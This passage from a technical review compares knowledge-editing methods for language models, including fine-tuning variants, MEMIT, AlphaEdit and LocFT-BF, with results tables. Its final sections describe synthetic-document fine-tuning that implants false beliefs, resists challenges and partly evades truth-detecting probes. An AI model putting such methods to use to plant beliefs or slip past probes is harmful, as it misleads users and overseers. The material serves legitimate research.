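The average for full fine-tuning combines very different results across models. Efficacy fell by 4.5% on GPT-J, 35% on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 2. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, efficacy dropped from 86.0% to 22.7%. Unedited models often get a similar share of zsRE answers right, so nearly all the edits may have disappeared. On GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT's efficacy rose slightly after full fine-tuning.

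Cheng and colleagues report separate results for MEND, but only with DoRA. The figures are efficacy in percent on zsRE.

| Model | 1,000 edits, before | 1,000 edits, after | 10,000 edits, before | 10,000 edits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66.6 | 48.9 | 52.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-J | 68.3 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 2 | 71.2 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 44.6 |

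MEND loses between 23% and 39% of its efficacy after fine-tuning, which is similar to the average for the other editors. In all eight cases the fall is between 17 and 19 points, which is oddly uniform given how much the results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit vary. MEND's CounterFact results can't show how much efficacy fine-tuning removes, because efficacy was already below 1% beforehand. Even an unedited model would normally do better than that in a two-way comparison, so the edits had probably gone badly wrong.

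Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with fine-tuning, ROME and MALMEN, the hypernetwork editor that combines changes by least squares. They then trained the edited models on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions with answers, after removing any examples related to the edits.

The comparison set was 100 facts that the model had known before editing. Editing reduced the model's recall of these facts from 100% to about 80%, but later training hardly reduced it further. The edited facts generally faded more. MALMEN's edits held up best overall, lasting about as well as the model's original knowledge on three of the four tasks. MALMEN's edits did worse when the later training used other facts in the CounterFact format, where ROME's edits lasted longest.

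This is encouraging for hypernetworks, but the test used only 50 facts, each edited singly, so it doesn't show that MALMEN's edits would last as well after a batch of thousands. MEND's results also suggest caution, because its edits lost more of their efficacy when there were 10,000 than when there were 1,000.

Edits may fade because they change the model much less than later training does. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the models' activations much more than editing did. Edits that later disappeared had also produced smaller shifts than those that survived. An edit that makes the new answer only slightly more likely than the old one would be easy to undo, even if it has the same efficacy score as a stronger edit.

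The two studies had conflicting results on whether freezing the edited layers protects an edit. Wen and Zhang edited one early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers above a cutoff. More edits survived when the cutoff was higher, and when they trained only the layers after the 40th, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, with 100% efficacy on CounterFact. Efficacy fell to 90.6% after they trained all the layers, and to 60.3% after they trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed.

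The position of the trained layers may explain part of the difference. An edited matrix produces the new answer when it receives the right input. Training the layers below it can change that input even if the matrix itself stays the same, while training only the layers above leaves the input unchanged. Cheng and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that each layer has to change more when fewer layers can change. Someone who wants to keep an edit should therefore freeze the edited layer and the layers below it, then test the edit again after training.

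## Fine-tuning with a different update order, loss and training text

Most of the fine-tuning baselines so far train on one edit until the model has learned it, use a single wording of the fact, and do nothing to protect other answers. They also often change a layer that researchers chose for a different editor. Fine-tuning doesn't require any of these choices, and several groups have tried others.

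### Going back over earlier edits

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues point out that model-editing researchers run fine-tuning in an unusual order. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times and takes a small step on each example or batch. Editing researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next and never return. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training and the ordinary kind breadth-first. In their slides, they argue that the wrong pipeline led to the wrong conclusion about fine-tuning.

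The two towers from the MALMEN example show why the order matters. The Space Needle's input, (1, 0), should give +1 (Paris), and the Eiffel Tower's, (0.8, 0.6), should give −1 (Seattle). If the weights start at zero, training on the first edit moves them to (1, 0). The Eiffel Tower's output is then 0.8, so the second edit has to lower it by 1.8, which moves the weights to (−0.44, −1.08). The Space Needle's output is now −0.44, so the model places it in Seattle instead of Paris.

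Depth-first training stops there. If training instead keeps returning to both edits, the outputs at the end of each pass are as follows.

| Pass | Space Needle | Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.97 | −1 |

The weights approach (1, −3), which is the solution that MALMEN's least-squares step finds directly.

Yang and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first update orders on 1,000 zsRE edits, training on one edit at a time in both cases and keeping the other settings the same. The edited models wrote their own answers. The results below are for FT-M, with the depth-first score before each arrow and the breadth-first score after it. General ability is the average score on five ordinary tasks.

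| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | General ability | General ability, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

This is strong evidence that later edits had been overwriting earlier ones. On Llama 3, depth-first training left 51% of the first 200 edits and 96% of the last 200 in place, while repeated passes left at least 97% of every group of 200 in place. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives more of its trainable weights to the matrices that matter most, gained even more, with its efficacy on Llama 3 rising from 3.8% to 90.5%.

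The new order doesn't restore general ability, which stays far below that of the unedited models and even falls slightly on Mistral. It helps to use mini-batches, so that each step follows the average gradient of several edits instead of the gradient of one. With larger batches, FT-M's general ability rose above AdaLoRA's, but its generalisation was slightly lower.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise in single-edit gradients. Averaging over a batch partly cancels the parts of the gradient that differ between edits. If those parts are independent, a batch of 16 has a quarter of the random variation of a single edit. But larger batches also mean fewer steps, since a pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 steps with single edits and only 20 with batches of 50. With an optimiser like Adam, whose steps are roughly the same size whatever the gradient, fewer steps limit how far the weights can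 move. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

### A loss on the last token

In the same experiment, a baseline called FT-L scored at most 0.6% for efficacy on every model and dataset, whichever update order it used. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which covers only the last token of the answer. If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and each name is one token, FT-L trains the model to produce "Coppola" but does not teach it to begin with "Horacio" when it generates the answer itself. FT-M's loss covers every token of the target and leaves out the prompt.

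This doesn't fully explain the near-zero scores on CounterFact, where many answers are a single short name. The end-of-answer token may also contribute. Yang and colleagues added it to every target, for all methods, so that the models would learn when to stop. If FT-L's loss is computed only on that token, the training teaches the model only to stop.

Either way, these scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Meng and colleagues' bounded version had an efficacy of 99.1% on single edits. The baseline that scores about 0% shares the name but is in practice a different method, and it fails because its loss depends very little on the new fact.

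Papers from 2026 still use the label FT-L. It is the only fine-tuning baseline in *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where edits teach a model to reproduce a whole passage in answer to a question. On one of the paper's datasets, unedited Llama 3 scored 22.7 for word overlap with the passage, and FT-L lowered this to 13.4. If they ran the version of FT-L that computes the loss on the last token, it could hardly have done better on long passages. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses FT-L, describing it as fine-tuning a limited set of layers for each edit request.

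*LOKI* (2026) includes fine-tuning and AdaLoRA "as a lower bound on performance". That description fits only the way editing papers usually run these methods, given how much AdaLoRA improved when the update order changed. *KLOD* uses a stronger baseline, LocFT-BF, which Yang and colleagues built from their findings.

### Choosing the layer by trial

To decide where to train, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each layer of three models separately. They did five separate runs per layer, which trained the whole layer, only its attention, only its MLP, only the first MLP matrix, and only the second. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so it required 160 runs of 1,000 zsRE edits each.

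Almost every location gave nearly perfect efficacy, which matches the finding that random units work well once their vectors are trained. Location mattered more for the other two measures, generalisation and general ability. Generalisation was best in early layers, around the 3rd to 8th, and when training changed more of the layer, while general ability was best in later layers and when training changed a single MLP matrix.

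Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability, reasoning that better training text can improve generalisation. They chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22 in Llama 3 and of layer 6 in Qwen, and all of layer 23 in Mistral. LocFT-BF combines these locations with repeated passes and mini-batches. The next table compares it with other editors after 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives efficacy / generalisation / general ability.

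| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

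LocFT-BF also had the highest efficacy on CounterFact and on a set of recent Wikipedia facts. It beat the next best method by an average of 33.7 percentage points across the three models and three datasets. It takes less than a second per edit and, unlike RLEdit, needs no training examples beyond the edits.

The comparison somewhat favours LocFT-BF. Yang and colleagues searched for its best location using zsRE edits and three of the five tasks in the general ability score. For the other editors, they tuned the batch size and otherwise kept the official settings. But tuning alone probably does not explain a lead of over 30 points on most models.

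### Weak generalisation on CounterFact

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF's efficacy is 99.7% on all three models, but its generalisation is only 12% to 40%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low generalisation to a quirk of the dataset rather than a limitation of fine-tuning, because the reworded prompts start with irrelevant text. One prompt, for example, puts a stray name and a list number before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays. But people often ask a question after other text, so an edit that fails on seven out of eight such prompts, as on Qwen, isn't much use in practice.

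Yang and colleagues showed that the problem is at least partly fixable. They gave LocFT-BF five versions of each edit prompt with random text in front, because MEMIT and AlphaEdit both train with such text. They also ran the original method, without the added text, in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning library, and compared it with training all the model's weights. The figures are generalisation scores after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

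| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 39.9 | 6.7 | 18.1 |
| MEMIT | 48.5 | 28.2 | 40.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 33.2 | 39.5 | 11.8 |
| LocFT-BF, random text added | 50.9 | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory | 71.5 | 58.6 | 41.8 |
| All weights, in LlamaFactory | 95.1 | 95.7 | 76.2 |

Switching libraries more than doubled the score on Llama 3, a bigger gain than the random text gave. Yang and colleagues suggest that low-level differences caused this, such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over examples, a detail few papers would mention when describing a baseline.

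Training all the weights generalises best, but Yang and colleagues reject it as too destructive. They are clearly right about Llama 3 and Mistral, whose general ability fell to 31.5 and 15.6. This is less clear for Qwen, whose general ability fell from 58.5 to 53.5 on CounterFact and did not fall on zsRE. Generalisation on zsRE was also nine points higher than with LocFT-BF in the same library.

### No test on neighbouring facts

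Yang and colleagues replace the usual specificity measure with general ability, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of damage. They report no scores on neighbourhood prompts in the main results or the appendix. General ability can't replace specificity, because an edit could make the model place every Seattle landmark in Paris without changing its scores in school mathematics, translation and sentiment analysis.

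The closest available evidence comes from *KLOD*, which uses the same fine-tuning pipeline as LocFT-BF. Without its KL penalties, its specificity on CounterFact was only 2.0. That version isn't identical to LocFT-BF, but its score suggests that repeated passes and a well-chosen layer aren't enough to protect neighbouring facts.

The same gap appears in the largest tests. Yang and colleagues made up to 100,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 and Qwen. With LocFT-BF, efficacy stayed close to 100% and general ability changed little, while with RLEdit and UltraEdit, general ability dropped sharply beyond 20,000 edits. After 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, LocFT-BF reached 99.8% efficacy and 57.6% generalisation, and the general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

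This is an impressive number of edits for one model to hold. Generalisation is weaker and seems to get worse in larger models. With only 1,000 edits, it was 83.4% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 68.3% on the 72-billion-parameter one.

### Edits that arrive one at a time

A reasonable objection to repeated passes is that they require a list of edits, while in practice corrections may arrive over months. Depth-first training was meant to imitate that situation. The objection also affects the comparison with RLEdit, UltraEdit and AlphaEdit, which apply each edit only once.

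Yang and colleagues reply that real edits seldom arrive strictly one by one. When they do, a developer can add each new edit to the earlier ones and run a new round of training on the whole list. If a short delay is acceptable, the developer can instead collect edits into a small batch before training.

A rough calculation supports the second option more than the first. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit on Llama 3, so training on 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on all edits so far after every new one would take about two weeks of computing to reach 3,000, while retraining after every 100 would take three and a half hours. The LlamaFactory version is almost seven times as fast, so the computing time seems acceptable for most uses. But Yang and colleagues report no test of either scheme, and repeated rounds of training might do more damage than a single one.

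### Rewordings and unedited facts

The edits so far use one sentence per fact. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, changed only the loss and the training text of ordinary fine-tuning. They applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J together, mostly using LoRA to save computation. In the table, each fine-tuning row after the first adds one change to the row above it.

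| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| Random text before the prompt | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| Other facts added | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

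The first change defines FT-M. For "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", the model no longer trains on predicting "The mother tongue of", only on predicting "English". This improves efficacy, presumably because the whole training signal now concerns the new fact.

The second change adds 15 "pseudo-paraphrases" of each edit. Each is the original sentence, rather than a real rewording, preceded by a few words that the model generated, such as "The present invention relates." They raise generalisation by 30 points. CounterFact's test prompts also begin with irrelevant text, so the training closely resembles the test, and generalisation to real rewordings might improve less.

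The third change is the most important. Gangadhar and Stratos add 20 random facts from the dataset's training split for every edit, which almost doubles specificity. Without these facts, a model can learn to give the new answer to any question with the same relation, as the retrained KE and MEND probably did. When the training text includes other subjects with other answers, doing this raises the loss, so the model has to take the subject into account.

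The random facts may not all be true. One of the paper's two examples places Haines Borough, Alaska, in Nevada. If many of the 200,000 added sentences are false, training on them also changes the model's answers about their subjects, and the specificity score wouldn't measure this change.

Gangadhar and Stratos improved the results further by training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA. Efficacy was 98.8, generalisation 96.8 and specificity 80.2, about three points below the unedited model's. When they trained the same layers without the other facts, specificity was 54.2.

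They also made single edits to GPT-2 XL on the test that Meng and colleagues had used for the older baselines. With so little data, the 15 most similar facts worked better than random ones.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT, as run by Meng and colleagues | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with added text and similar facts | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
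| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Generalisation is the same as before, and specificity is almost 29 points higher. About three quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and ROME on this test therefore came from the way fine-tuning was run. Unlike plain fine-tuning, however, this version needs a supply of similar facts as well as the edit.

The fine-tuned model still does poorly at generating free text. After the 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the fluency score fell from 622 to 352, which indicates very repetitive writing. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text, with a weight of 0.1, raised it to 609 and lowered the overall edit score by less than two points. But with this added loss, the consistency score, which compares the model's writing with a text about the new fact, was 29.2, no better than the unedited model's 29.4, while MEMIT scored 40.1. The fine-tuned model correctly completes the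 sentence that states the new fact but doesn't seem to use the fact when it writes about the subject.

### Restricting the directions of the update

The form of the weight change, instead of the training text, can also protect other facts. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which first choose a hidden state that would produce the new answer, then solve for weight changes in several layers that should create it. In Llama 3, these weight changes failed to produce about a third of the intended change to the hidden state.

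DOW-KE therefore drops the intermediate target. Like fine-tuning, it follows the gradient of the loss on the answer, with random text before the prompts and a KL penalty. But the change to each matrix must have the form

$$\Delta = P A B,$$

and only A is trained. B is computed beforehand from the inputs of the edits and from typical inputs in general text. For an input k in one of the protected directions, Bk is zero, so the output for k stays the same whatever A becomes. P does a similar job for the outputs, by keeping the change out of directions that other knowledge uses.

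After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, DOW-KE scored 99.9 for efficacy, 96.6 for generalisation and 78.9 for specificity. AlphaEdit scored 98.9, 94.2 and 67.9. In a version without one of DOW-KE's refinements, protecting more directions raised specificity from 71.6 to 84.6 and lowered generalisation from 97.5 to 94.7, so users can choose how to balance the two.

Chen and colleagues copied the fine-tuning baseline's scores in this comparison (83.3, 67.8 and 46.6) from earlier papers, and they cite LocFT-BF without testing it. The results are good evidence that gradient descent can make specific edits when its directions are restricted, but they don't show how much better DOW-KE is than well-run fine-tuning.

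### Documents that take the fact for granted

Fine-tuning on a sentence with random words in front of it teaches the model one statement. The text from which a model originally learned its facts is much more varied, and much of it mentions a fact only in passing. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to reproduce this kind of text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach 24 false facts to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, usually training a separate copy of the model for each fact. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

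The method has three steps.

1. A language model receives a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It plans many kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises them.
2. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each document, which they leave out of the loss, and mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.
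3. They fine-tune the model with LoRA on 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages, using the same kind of loss as in the original training.

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", which covers how widely the model applies the fact, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. They compared the method with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts.

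Slocum and colleagues tested how widely models apply the false cake fact by asking them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents usually answered in line with the false fact, as did prompted models, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. AlphaEdit edits single sentences, so the researchers had to break each description into many short claims. Giving it more versions of each claim didn't consistently help.

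Only the document-trained models mostly kept to the false fact when challenged, both when a prompt told them "You were just finetuned on something false" and over four turns of debate with another model. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on the answers, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The method works much less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also applied linear classifiers, trained to separate true from false statements, to the activations of a smaller Llama model. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training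 data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that a model treats a fact as false, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifiers may have responded to those words.

Slocum and colleagues isolated the effect of varied text by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they came from, going down to paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact but a large difference on questions about its consequences. A model trained on paraphrases can therefore pass a generalisation test and still be unable to use the fact elsewhere.

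Training on the documents has its own side effects. A model trained to treat a failed ALS drug as a success mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The web pages and the tag reduced these irrelevant mentions but did not eliminate them. The tests measure how often the model mentions the fact, so they don't show whether its answers about similar drugs changed.

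Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whether various names were real or fictional. The model was worse at this after training on documents about a single false fact, although its scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed.

Cost is the main obstacle to using this method for many edits. At 2025 prices, generating 40,000 documents for one fact costs $16 to $80, depending on the model used, so 3,000 facts would cost at least $48,000, excluding training. More plausible facts typically need only 2,000 to 10,000 documents for the model to adopt the false answer.

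Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact by training one model on documents about many facts. They put each document's fact before it in a tagged system prompt, and after training they put new facts in the tag. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. But when users pushed back, this model maintained the fact less often than models trained on documents about only one fact.
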